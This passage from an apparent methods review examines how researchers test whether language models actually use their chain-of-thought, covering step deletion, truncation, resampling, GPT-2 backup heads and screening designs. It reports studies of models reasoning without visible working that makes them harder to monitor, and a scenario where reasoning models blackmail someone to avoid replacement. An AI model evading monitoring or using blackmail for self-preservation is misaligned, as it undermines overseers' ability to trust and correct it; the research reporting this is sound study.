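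The strangest result is in the last row, where o4-mini matched its original verdict in 9% of runs when it had the review and all of its own reasoning in a new order. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would have matched about half the time, so most of the other replies were probably not verdicts at all. A blank or unreadable reply counts as a changed answer. Basu and Chakraborty moved another of o4-mini's tests from film reviews to mathematics to avoid a content filter, which may have blocked some replies here too. Misreading replies can also change a result greatly. A faulty program had put Claude Opus's necessity on news stories at 73%, and the figure fell to 3.5% after they fixed it.

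A high necessity score is therefore no more reliable than a low one unless the researcher also tests the full trace with the same prompt. This weakens the paper's claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their reasoning steps, because much of the evidence comes from o4-mini.

### Necessity and the number of routes

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with the bound discussed earlier. The bound allows GPT-5.4 at most 1,000 independent routes on film reviews, but they read it as requiring at least 1,000. That many routes would be impossible anyway, because GPT-5.4's traces on film reviews average about seven steps, and a seven-step trace can contain at most seven routes that share no steps. The 0.1% necessity figure is an average over roughly 3,000 deletions, about three of which changed the verdict. It doesn't describe any particular trace, since a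 seven-step trace can only have a necessity of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on.

If extra steps never spoil an answer, necessity depends only on the steps that every route shares, not on the number of routes. A ten-step trace whose routes share only the final step has a necessity of 10%, whether it has two routes or five.

The paper also includes a theorem that necessity equals the average size of a step's causal effect on the answer. The theorem holds because Basu and Chakraborty define that effect as the difference between the answer with the full trace and the answer with only that step missing. The single-removal test makes the same comparison, so the theorem does not rule out errors caused by redundancy.

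### The evidence that survives

The accuracy comparison does not rely on the bound, and it is convincing for some models. On film reviews, reasoning changes accuracy by −1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2, −5 for Claude Opus and +6 for GPT-OSS. These models can evidently judge a review without writing anything first, so it is unsurprising that deleting a written step rarely matters. "Decoration" may well be the right description of their reasoning here, but a model that can answer without a trace may still use one when it has it. Zhao and colleagues' score partly addresses this possibility by testing each step both with the rest of the trace intact and with it disturbed.

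The results of an experiment on artificial questions also hold up in part. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 questions of each of four kinds, including reviews with a single emotional keyword and reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Necessity rose from 3% on the single-keyword reviews to 35% on the conflicting ones for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS. The same model's steps can therefore look decorative on one kind of review and much less so on another. One explanation is that removing a step can change the verdict when the steps conflict, but when they all agree, the remaining steps still support the same verdict.

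### Single deletions beside truncation

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* provides better evidence of joint dependence because it deletes steps one at a time and in bulk, with nearly the same prompt. The researchers collected 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models on grade-school and harder competition problems. To test an altered trace, they closed the model's thinking phase, supplied the opening words of a final answer and allowed at most 64 tokens. This left the model little room to write out a missing calculation and should have led nearly every reply to contain a readable answer.

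Deleting a single step changed the answer in 205 of 11,549 cases (1.8%). The rate ranged from 0 of 698 for DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school problems to 8.9% for Qwen3 on the same benchmark. The paper concludes that more than 90% of steps are individually dispensable. This is accurate for steps deleted one at a time, but a percentage of steps can make a trace look less fragile than it is. Qwen3's traces on those problems average 16 steps, so 8.9% is about one and a half critical steps per trace.

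These results conflict with those of Basu and Chakraborty, who report a necessity of 91% and 93% on the same grade-school benchmark for two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it). *How Much Thinking is Enough?* finds 0% for DeepSeek-R1 itself and 4.4% for a third, still smaller distilled model. The gap of almost 90 points is more likely due to the prompts than to model size, which hardly explains so large a difference. One study forces an immediate answer in a fixed format, while the other sends the model a new question with its old reasoning attached.

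The bulk deletions truncate the trace, keeping only the first *k* steps. The smallest *k* that still yields the correct answer is called the critical point, and every step after it counts as redundant. By this measure, between 61% and 93% of a trace is redundant, depending on the model and benchmark, and the median critical point is the first step in six of the eight model-benchmark combinations. When an outside model, GPT-4o mini, was given the same partial traces, the redundant share was 31% to 60%.

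One comparison in these data shows an interaction. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the median critical point is step 5, so in at least half of its correct traces, deleting everything after step 4 loses the answer. Yet only 7 of 1,416 single-step deletions (0.5%) lost it. The traces average 32 steps, so if the separate effects added up, deleting all 32 steps would lose the answer in about 16% of traces. Deleting most of them actually loses it in at least 50%. A trace that stops after four steps is an unusual input, which may account for some of the loss, but the gap is too wide for single deletions to be a reasonable guide to what the trace contributes.

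The closing steps help explain why deleting a single step so rarely changes the answer. In a separate test on 120 competition traces per model, the last 5% of the steps written by the model QwQ always yielded the right answer, presumably because they state it. More than half of QwQ's traces also yield the right answer from the first step alone. If the opening and the ending of a long trace are each enough to produce the answer, deleting any one step should not change it. On these problems, only 3 of 2,604 single deletions did so.

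The researchers start truncation at *k* = 1 and never test an empty trace, so a model that needs no reasoning gets the same score as one that needs only its first step. On grade-school problems, the average critical point is 1.1 for Qwen3 and 1.2 for QwQ, close to the minimum of 1, so these models may be answering from the question alone. The critical point is also defined as the first *k* that works, even if the model would go wrong again at a later one, which favors a finding of redundancy.

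One of the paper's examples shows that a short critical point can reveal little. The problem gives the domain of log *x*² as *x* < *a* or *x* > *b* and asks for *a* + *b*. DeepSeek-R1 establishes in its first step that *x* can be anything except zero, so *a* and *b* are both 0, and then spends 85 more steps deriving the same result in other ways and doubting the notation. The later steps plainly repeat the first, which could explain the short critical point, but a capable model could also see at once that the answer is 0. The experiment has no run that would distinguish these explanations.

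On the hardest competition problems, the average critical point rises to between 16 and 32 steps, depending on the model. The question and a short opening are often not enough for these problems, so the trace must contribute something, even though more than 90% of the steps are individually dispensable at every difficulty level.

### Redacting medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Each model first gave an answer and an explanation. For each step of the explanation, the researchers then blacked out the corresponding part of the question and ran the model again. This removes a premise, though the researchers describe it as removing a reasoning step. The model can write an entirely new explanation from the rest of the question.

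About 10% of these removals changed the answer. Exam questions often describe several findings that point to the same diagnosis, as in the case of cholesterol embolization, so one would expect a low figure even from a model that weighs every finding. The models did respond to their input, choosing a wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases when the researchers added a line that named it as correct.

The researchers also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and they take this as a sign that the explanations were unfaithful. They compare the damage rate, which is the average share of removals that spoil an initially correct answer, with the rescue rate, which is the average share that fix an initially wrong one. For ChatGPT, the rescue rate is higher by 0.28.

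ChatGPT got 92 of the 100 questions right, so the damage rate covers those 92 answers and the rescue rate covers only the eight wrong ones. Its overall accuracy fell by about 2 points after the removals, so they spoiled more answers than they fixed. The published figures imply a damage rate of about 5% and a rescue rate of about 33%, or roughly 4.6 spoiled answers and 2.6 fixed ones per 100 removals.

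Some of the rescues may be due to chance rather than the missing text. The models ran at their default settings, which normally involve some randomness, so a model that narrowly got a question wrong could easily get it right on a second attempt. Repeating the unaltered question several times would show how often this happens.

The study also helps check the results of Basu and Chakraborty, who tested the same Gemini model on questions from the same medical benchmark. They report an accuracy of 42%, compared with 89% in Afolabi and colleagues, and a necessity of 65%. They describe the wrong answers as real errors rather than failures to read the model's replies. Different prompts could explain part of the gap in accuracy, but unreadable replies would explain both the low accuracy and the high necessity.

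### Three explanations of an unchanged answer

An answer may survive the removal of a step for at least three reasons. Another step may carry the same information, the model may compute the answer from the question without using the trace, or it may detect the gap and work out the missing step from the surrounding text. The audits give some reason to take each possibility seriously. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* made this kind of repair easier by telling the model that one step had been removed.

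The second explanation has become much more plausible as models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, measures how hard a mathematics problem they can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Most grade-school problems would take such a student far less than 6 minutes, so even some older models could probably solve them without writing any working.

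AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats this as one of several signs that models are becoming harder to oversee. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that oversight relies on are weakening faster than they had expected. The trend is likely to continue, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a written trace as their underlying ability to predict text improves. Audits that rely on easy questions will therefore produce more and more null results, regardless of how models use their reasoning on hard ones.

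None of this proves that a particular model ignored a particular trace. To find out which explanation applies, a researcher needs two joint removals as well as the single one. The first removes a step and every other step that states the same information. The second removes the whole trace. In every run, the question and format stay the same, and the model has to answer immediately so that it cannot write a new trace.

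| What the researcher removes | Another step has the information | The question is enough | The model repairs the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| The step and all its restatements | Answer changes | Same answer | Same answer |
| The whole trace | Answer changes | Same answer | Answer changes |

The single removal gives the same result in all three columns, but the two joint removals distinguish them. For the Huhulian problem, the researcher would delete the step that calculates 7.2% and any later sentence that repeats the figure. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on the repetitions. If the answer stayed the same, the model could still multiply 24% by 30% without them. Emptying the trace would then show whether it needed any of its written steps to do so.

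The test needs only 2*n* + 2 runs for a trace of *n* steps: one with the full trace, *n* with a single step removed, *n* with a step and its restatements removed, and one with an empty trace. That is one fewer than Basu and Chakraborty used, although someone has to identify the restatements first, and missing one would make redundancy look like repair. The results also need to be read problem by problem, because a model may answer some problems from the question alone and depend on its trace for others, and an average necessity of 1% would hide the difference.

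If removing the whole trace doesn't change the answer, the model could have produced that answer without the trace, but it may still have used the trace when it was there. To test this, the researcher can alter information instead of deleting it, for example by changing 7.2% to 8.2% everywhere it appears. A model that then answers 8.2% is using its trace. The change has to cover every copy, because a model that finds 8.2% in one step and 7.2% in the next may use the correct figure.

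## How a unit is removed and how the model compensates

Researchers measure an interaction by comparing runs with units present to runs with units absent, so its size depends on what they put in an absent unit's place. In the Huhulian problem, they could remove the premise that 24% of television owners have at least four by deleting it or by changing 24% to 26%. A model that remembers the problem might still answer 7.2% after the deletion, but use the wrong figure after the change and answer 7.8%. Conversely, a model might work out 7.8% after the change, choose the nearest of the five options, 7.2%, and so appear not to use the premise. The same model might have to guess after the deletion.

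Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, states the same point formally for components inside a network, assuming that their contributions to a score add up. The effect of deleting a component does not limit the effect of swapping in its value from another input, or vice versa. Suppose a component adds 5 to the score on each of two inputs. Swapping in its value from the other input changes nothing, but deleting it lowers the score by 5. If it instead adds 0 on the input being tested and 3 on the other, deleting it changes nothing and the swap raises the score by 3.

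The table compares four common ways of making a unit absent.

| Intervention | What stays fixed | What it can hide | What it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the unit | All the other text | The role of a step whose result appears in a later step | A gap that confuses the model |
| Mask the unit, so that the model cannot draw on it later | Every word, including the later steps | The same | Effects of an input unlike any in training |
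| Change a number in the unit | All the other text, including other copies of the number | Use of the number, if the model relies on another copy | A conflict between the copies |
| Resample the step and let the model write the rest | Only the text before the step | The role of an idea that the model returns to later | Effects that really belong to the new later steps |

With the first three interventions, the researcher must also decide whether the model answers immediately or continues writing first. Answering immediately keeps the trace fixed, but the model may fail only because it needed a few more steps. If it continues writing, it can rebuild what was removed, which can hide its dependence on several units even when the researcher removes them all at once.

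### Steps that repeat the content of earlier steps

The premises of a question are often separate facts, but a model writes each reasoning step after reading the earlier ones. Suppose that finding the price of a ticket takes a long calculation. Step 3 concludes that a ticket costs 12 dollars, step 5 says that four tickets cost 48 dollars, and the model adds a booking fee of 5 dollars to get 53. A researcher then deletes step 3, keeps the rest and asks for an immediate answer. The model adds 5 to 48 and still gets 53, so step 3 looks unused, even though the model needed it to write step 5.

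Whether the two steps in a given trace interact depends on how much the model can compute without writing it down. For a model strong enough to multiply 12 by 4 and add 5 in one go, either step is enough and the contrast is −1, a redundancy. For a weaker model that can't, the output is 1 with both steps, 0 with only step 3, 1 with only step 5 and 0 with neither, so the contrast is 0 and the steps don't interact.

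The run with step 5 but not step 3 is also unnatural, because a model would rarely write the total for four tickets without first finding the price of one. (Correlated inputs cause a similar problem for variance-based sensitivity analysis.) Deleting both steps avoids the unnatural combination and tests whether the answer depends on the price at all.

The researcher can also delete step 3 and everything after it, and let the model continue. The model will then write something like step 5 only if it finds the price again, so nearly every run contains both steps or neither. This shows how much the price matters, but the two runs in the contrast that contain only one of the steps are missing or very rare. Without them, the researcher can't tell how much of the effect comes from each step, or whether the steps interact.

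### Resampling in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this approach on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten competition-style mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces average 144 sentences. To measure the importance of a sentence, they did the following:

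1. They kept the text before the sentence and had the model write the rest of the trace 100 times, starting with a new sentence in that position. They also collected 100 continuations that kept the original sentence.
2. From the runs with a new sentence, they kept only those in which it differed in meaning from the original. They judged this with a numerical measure of similarity, and counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for all pairs in the data.
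3. They compared the final answers in the two sets of runs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

For each possible answer, the divergence takes its probability without the sentence and multiplies it by the logarithm of that probability divided by the probability with the sentence. It then adds up the results. If the model answers 19 in 80% of runs and 20 in the other 20% when the sentence is present, but is evenly split without it, the importance is

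0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22.

The divergence is never negative, so it does not show whether the sentence helped or misled the model.

Testing every sentence of an average trace with this method takes about 14,400 continuations, compared with 145 runs for a single-removal test. Bogdan and colleagues analyzed fewer sentences by ignoring those written after the model had settled on an answer, meaning that it gave the same answer in more than 98% of continuations.

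They also tried the older method of interrupting the trace after each sentence and forcing an answer. Forced answers shift most after calculations, whereas resampling ranks sentences that make a plan or express doubt, such as a decision to go back and check, as most important. This difference makes sense if a plan largely determines which calculations follow. A model that loses one of those calculations will usually write it again, but a different plan can lead it to a different answer.

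One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which first leads the model to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped. The share of continuations that end correctly falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal, which leads to 419,430 and then to 19. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this turning point, because the model has only begun the conversion and has no new result yet.

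The importance of sentence 13 includes the effects of everything that follows from it, since the calculation that produces 19 comes much later. It also depends on the model not noticing the mistake another way. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle sentences with several sufficient causes, and resampling one sentence at a time can still miss a redundancy.

To isolate direct effects, they masked one sentence so that later text could not attend to it, kept all the words in place and measured how the model's predictions of each later sentence changed. The results agree only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation within a trace of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Perfect agreement is not expected, because the two methods remove different information. In the ticket example, masking step 3 leaves the 48 dollars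 in step 5 for the model to read, while resampling step 3 removes both step 3 and the 48 dollars.

### When the removed idea comes back

A model may replace a sentence with something different and then return to the same idea a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace, and they call the number of attempts needed the sentence's resilience. They then measure importance using only the runs in which nothing similar appears from that point on, which in effect removes the sentence and all its later restatements together.

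The method was applied to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair. The test used 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail, with 100 continuations generated for each sentence. Under the ordinary resampling measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. After excluding runs in which the removed sentence's idea returned, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important. Statements about the model's own survival usually stopped reappearing after one to four attempts to remove them, and they had almost no effect on the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

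The low figure for survival statements is informative because the model blackmailed at nearly the same rate without ever mentioning its survival. The high figure for plans is harder to interpret. A run in which no sentence proposes blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the model take another course, so part of the measured effect comes from keeping only those runs.

Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a sentence, such as one that raises an ethical concern. They wrote some sentences by hand, took some from other traces, and had the model generate others in context, resampling until one had the intended meaning. The sentences from outside the context barely changed the rate of blackmail. Those generated in context had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether. Part of the reason is that the model more often ignored sentences from outside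 the context. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 11.4% of those generated in context.

The wording of a replacement may matter even when its meaning is right. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports signs that models represent their own reasoning differently from the same reasoning in another style. An unchanged answer after a handwritten edit may therefore show only that the model gave the edit little weight.

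### Letting the model write on after an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took a correct trace, changed one step at a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On grade-school mathematics, Gemma-2-9B reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of runs, openly corrected the error in 1.6% and gave a wrong answer in 3.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it gave a wrong answer in 40.9% of runs.

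These results are reliable for wrong answers but not for whether each recovery was silent or open. Another language model classified the recoveries, and the share it classified as silent ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of its instructions.

Jia and Mu conclude that when the model recovers from a changed step, the written trace did not determine the answer. But the model can use the unchanged earlier steps of the trace to recover. For example, if the researcher changes 48 dollars to 58 in step 5, the model can go back to the 12 dollars in step 3 and multiply again.

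They prefer continuation to asking for the answer in a separate turn because, they argue, a new turn lets the model solve the question afresh. But the model can still see the question during the continuation and has room to work on it. In one of their own examples of a correction, the model notices that "the problem says 3, not 7".

Problem difficulty matters far more than the type of edit. Changes to numbers and operations led to wrong answers in 64.5% of runs on the multistep arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on grade-school problems. This is probably because the model can easily rebuild a missing result in a simple problem but not in a hard one. The same edit to the same kind of step can therefore reveal a dependence in a hard problem but miss it in a simple one.

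A model may still compensate when errors are repeated. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* inserted between one and five wrong continuations into traces by Phi-4-reasoning-plus on logic problems. Accuracy was 95.9% after one insertion and 98.2% after five. However, the model wrote a paragraph between insertions and could recover from each error before the next one arrived, so this result does not show that the errors would have no joint effect. A test of joint dependence would insert all five errors together and then ask for an immediate answer.

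### Backup heads in GPT-2

Models can also compensate without writing anything. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, for example, backup components in GPT-2 take over supplying a name. These components are among GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three heads called name movers do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output, and eight backup name movers normally contribute much less.

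The table gives the drop in the model's margin in favor of the correct name, which is normally 2.57.

| Heads disabled | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when disabled together |
|---|---|---|
| The three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Disabling all eleven heads does nearly twice as much damage as their separate effects predict. Within each group the effects roughly add up, so most of the interaction is between the groups. Treating each group as a single unit, the contrast is

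2.57 − 2.27 − 2.29 + 1.27 = −0.72,

which is a redundancy. It is only partial, because the model keeps about half its margin with all eleven heads disabled and still prefers the correct name 71% of the time.

Disabling the name movers removes a direct contribution of 2.52. The backups' direct contribution then rises from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39, an increase of about 1.17. The paper attributes the small drop in the margin to the backups, but by these figures they provide only about half of the compensation. Preventing the backups from responding, by holding them at their normal outputs, did reduce the margin by a further 0.57.

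The paper distinguishes inactive backup heads from irrelevant ones by measuring the effect of disabling each head, first with the name movers working and then with them disabled. It ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The underlying change in a head's effect on the output equals the sum of all its interactions with the name movers, including those that involve several name movers at once. For 141 candidate heads, this method takes 283 evaluations. Testing each candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 and miss the higher-order interactions.

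How a head is disabled affects the single-removal ranking more than the conditional one. The researchers replaced a head's output with zero, its average, its output at a random position in the test prompts, or matched random noise. Depending on the replacement, the single-removal ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above another randomly chosen head with a probability of 0.60 to 0.75 (chance is 0.5). For the conditional ranking, the probability was 0.94 to 0.97.

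The same idea works for the six-premise parcel puzzle. Suppose the researcher deletes *a*, which breaks the floor route, and then also deletes each of the other five premises, one at a time. Removing *c* or *d* now changes the answer, so five extra runs are enough to reveal the bicycle route. But the researcher may not know which premise to delete first, and starting with an irrelevant one such as *e* reveals nothing.

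Interactions between components also occur in models other than GPT-2. In eight other models, disabling the main heads together with heads selected by the conditional method did more damage than disabling the main heads together with randomly chosen ones. Khemais looked for the same kind of name-copying mechanism in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured an interaction in three of five test cases. Because these experiments disable parts of a network rather than remove parts of a text, they show that a model can have backup mechanisms, but not how often it uses premises as backups for one another.

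### Deleting every combination of sentences

Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, deleted premises in every combination. Their model has 395 million parameters, chooses from a fixed list of answers and writes no reasoning trace, so it cannot restore a deleted premise by writing it out. It can run its input through its middle layers one to four times.

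The test used 243 stories from StepGame, a benchmark in which each sentence gives the position of one object relative to another. The task is to find the relative position of two of the objects. Some sentences form the chain that connects them, and the rest are distractors. The researchers ran the model on every subset of sentences, which takes 1,024 runs for a ten-sentence story, and recorded the log probability it gave the correct answer. They then computed each sentence's Shapley value, which is the average change in log probability when that sentence is added, across every order of adding the sentences.

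Berghaus and colleagues chose Shapley values because deleted sentences interact. For example, a chain holds only if all of its links do. The Shapley values ranked a chain sentence above a distractor about 82% of the time.

Another conjunction appeared when the text was left in place but the model was prevented from updating its internal representation of some of it during the four passes. Updating only the question and story gave less than half of the accuracy gained by updating everything, and updating only the answer options gave none. If the full gain counts as 1, the contrast between the two groups is more than 0.5. Like the sentence-deletion result, this one comes from a single training run.

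Berghaus and colleagues warn that their values "describe dependence under the intervention that defines absence, not a causal mechanism". This warning applies to their finding that distractors mentioning one of the two objects in the question had negative values, which suggested that naming the object misled the model. To check, they took complete stories and changed one letter in a distractor, so that it mentioned an object in the question, an object in the middle of the chain or an object found nowhere else. Mentioning an object in the question lowered accuracy no more than mentioning one in the middle of the chain. Compared with mentioning an unconnected object, it lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with one pass and by less than one point with four.

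They suggest that the negative values come mainly from subsets where deletions have already broken the chain, so the distractor offers a false route to an answer. If so, the distractor interacts strongly with the missing sentences but has little effect when the story is complete. An average over all subsets mixes these two situations.

Deletion can also change the correct answer. The researchers ran the same analysis on puzzles in which four objects swap boxes six or eight times and the model has to say where one of them ends up. Removing a link from a StepGame chain leaves the model without enough information, but a swap puzzle is still a complete story after a swap is removed, often with a different correct answer. If the model then gives a lower probability to the original answer, it may have followed the new story correctly.

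## Screening with elementary effects

When an input has too many units to test every combination, researchers can test each unit in a random sample of contexts. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) proposed a way to do this for computer simulations with relatively few runs. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), modelers still often use it to identify the most influential inputs before an analysis that requires more computation.

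Morris's method measures elementary effects, each of which is the change in output when the researcher switches one unit and holds the others at a randomly chosen setting. The 14 runs that found nothing in the six-premise parcel puzzle also measured two effects per premise, but always with the other premises all present or all absent. Morris's random settings also include cases where only some of the other premises are present.

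### Walking a random path

For units that are either present or absent, the procedure is as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each of the *k* units to decide whether to include it, and run the model on the resulting set.
2. Put the units in random order.
3. Switch the first unit, adding it if it is absent and removing it if it is present, and run the model again. Leave that unit in its new state, switch the next one, and continue until every unit has switched once.
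4. For each unit, subtract the output without it from the output with it, whichever came first.
5. Repeat with a new starting set and a new order until there are *r* paths.

Suppose the coin tosses for the parcel puzzle select premises *b*, *d* and *e*, and the random order is *a*, *c*, *e*, *b*, *f*, *d*. The model names Dana when it has both floor premises (*a* and *b*) or both bicycle premises (*c* and *d*).

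| Switch | Premises now present | Output | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *b*, *d*, *e* | 0 | |
| Add *a* | *a*, *b*, *d*, *e* | 1 | *a*: 1 |
| Add *c* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | 1 | *c*: 0 |
| Remove *e* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 1 | *e*: 0 |
| Remove *b* | *a*, *c*, *d* | 1 | *b*: 0 |
| Add *f* | *a*, *c*, *d*, *f* | 1 | *f*: 0 |
| Remove *d* | *a*, *c*, *f* | 0 | *d*: 1 |

These seven runs show that *a* and *d* matter, which the earlier 14 did not. Another path might switch *a* while *b* is absent and give an effect of 0 for *a*.

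Each path takes *k* + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per unit, so *r* paths take *r*(*k* + 1) runs. Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues (2004) note in *Sensitivity Analysis in Practice* that measuring every effect with its own pair of runs would take 2*rk*. For ten paths through a 22-step trace, that is 440 runs instead of 230. Paths need fewer runs because most runs are used twice, as the end of one switch and the start of the next.

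### The mean, the mean absolute effect and the spread

Three numbers summarize the results for each unit. If *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*r*</sub> are its elementary effects on the *r* paths, they are

- the mean effect, μ = (*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *d*<sub>*r*</sub>) / *r*;
- the mean absolute effect, μ\* = (|*d*<sub>1</sub>| + … + |*d*<sub>*r*</sub>|) / *r*;
- the standard deviation, σ, which is the square root of the sum of (*d*<sub>*j*</sub> − μ)² divided by *r* − 1.

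Morris used the mean and standard deviation of the effects. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) added the mean absolute effect, because a unit that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others can have a mean near zero. In the coin puzzle, for example, Ana's premise has effects of +1 and −1, so its mean effect is 0 but its mean absolute effect is 1. The mean is still useful because comparing it with the mean absolute effect shows whether a unit always changes the output in the same direction.

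The table gives the values that the three numbers approach as the number of paths grows.

| Unit | Mean | Mean absolute | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that always adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either of two redundant clues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either of two clues that work only together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either premise about the coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Premise *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.48 |
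| Premise *e* or *f* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Premise *a* matters in 12 of its 32 contexts, which gives the mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.48.

If the output has no random noise, any difference between two of a unit's effects proves that the unit interacts with another. Without interactions, adding a premise would change the output by the same amount in every context. This proof works because a premise can change in only one way, from absent to present. With numeric inputs, effects can also differ because the response to the input itself is curved, as Woods and Lewis (2015) note in *Design of Experiments for Screening*. Matching effects do not rule out interactions in either setting, since a premise with the same effect on ten paths may still interact in a context that none of them reached.

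### Random answers

When the output is a sampled answer, chance alone can produce a spread in the elementary effects. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time whether or not a certain premise is present, and the researcher samples one answer per run. The two answers being compared then differ in correctness 32% of the time. Although the premise has no effect on accuracy, it gets a mean absolute effect of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.57, so it looks almost as influential as premise *a* and more interactive.

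The noise adds to the variance of the effects, so the researcher can estimate it and subtract it. This requires running each set *m* times, with *m* at least 2, and using the average output. If *s*<sub>1</sub>² and *s*<sub>0</sub>² are the variances among the repeated answers with and without the unit, then

corrected variance = σ² − average of (*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>0</sub>²) / *m*,

where the average is over the *r* paths. In the example, five answers per run reduce the noise variance from 0.32 to 0.064. The corrected variance will then be close to zero for a unit with no interactions, and sometimes slightly negative. Only a value well above zero, relative to its own uncertainty, is evidence of an interaction.

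The mean absolute effect is harder to correct, because taking absolute values turns negative noise into positive noise. Even with five answers per run, the useless premise scores 0.19. One can instead average the squares of the effects and subtract the same noise term. When the true effects are all 0, 1 or −1, squaring them gives the same result as taking absolute values. One can also record the probability that the model gives to an answer, which removes the sampling noise.

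Noise is a bigger problem in longer traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines significance tests that compare the model's answers step by step. On long reasoning traces with hundreds of comparisons each, the ordinary test wrongly flagged at least one step in 25% of traces where no step had an effect. On real traces, when the researchers selected steps using half of the data, only 10% of the selections held up in the other half. A screening study with noisy answers should therefore pass the same split-half check before anyone interprets its ranking.

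### How many paths are enough

Morris used three or four paths, and later users have generally preferred 10 to 50. Each path has a 20 in 32 chance of testing premise *a* in a context where it doesn't matter, so with four paths the premise has a 15% chance of scoring zero. With ten paths, the chance falls to about 1%.

The method has worked well in simulation. Saltelli and colleagues used four paths (84 runs) to separate the ten important inputs of a 20-input test function from the rest. They also applied ten paths (1,040 runs) to a model of three fish populations with 103 inputs. Every input with a large mean absolute effect also had a large standard deviation, so none of the important inputs had a purely additive effect.

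Sampling has little advantage for small inputs. Ten paths through six premises take 70 runs, while running all 64 combinations gives the exact value of every effect. Storing results and skipping repeated sets would reduce the 70 runs to about 44 on average, but about 20 more would cover all 64 combinations. With ten premises, ten paths take 110 runs and all combinations take 1,024.

Random contexts also do poorly when many units can substitute for one another. Suppose the parcel puzzle had six clues, each sufficient alone. A given clue then matters only when the other five are absent, which is 1 of its 32 contexts. Ten paths miss it with probability (31/32)<sup>10</sup>, or about 73%. With probability 31%, no path passes through the empty set and all six clues score zero. A 95% chance of catching a given clue would take 95 paths, or 665 runs, more than ten times as many as the full table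 requires. Comparing the full input with the empty one, however, would show in two runs that the answer depended on the clues.

In the reverse case, six premises work only together. Each also matters in just 1 of 32 contexts, but that context is the full input, so the ordinary single-removal test detects all six. Researchers should therefore test the full input, the empty input, and every single removal from the full input, in addition to the random paths.

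The three numbers also don't identify a unit's partners. Premises *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* get identical scores, so the scores don't show that *a* works with *b* rather than with *c*. The scores would be the same if the model instead needed at least one floor premise and at least one bicycle premise. Premise *a* would then matter when *b* was absent and at least one bicycle premise was present, which is again 12 of 32 contexts.

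The individual run records contain more information than the scores. In every run where switching *a* changes the output, *b* is present. But ten paths give only about four such cases, and an irrelevant premise has a 1 in 16 chance of being present in all four. The researcher can use the records to find a possible partner for *a*, but needs further runs to confirm it.

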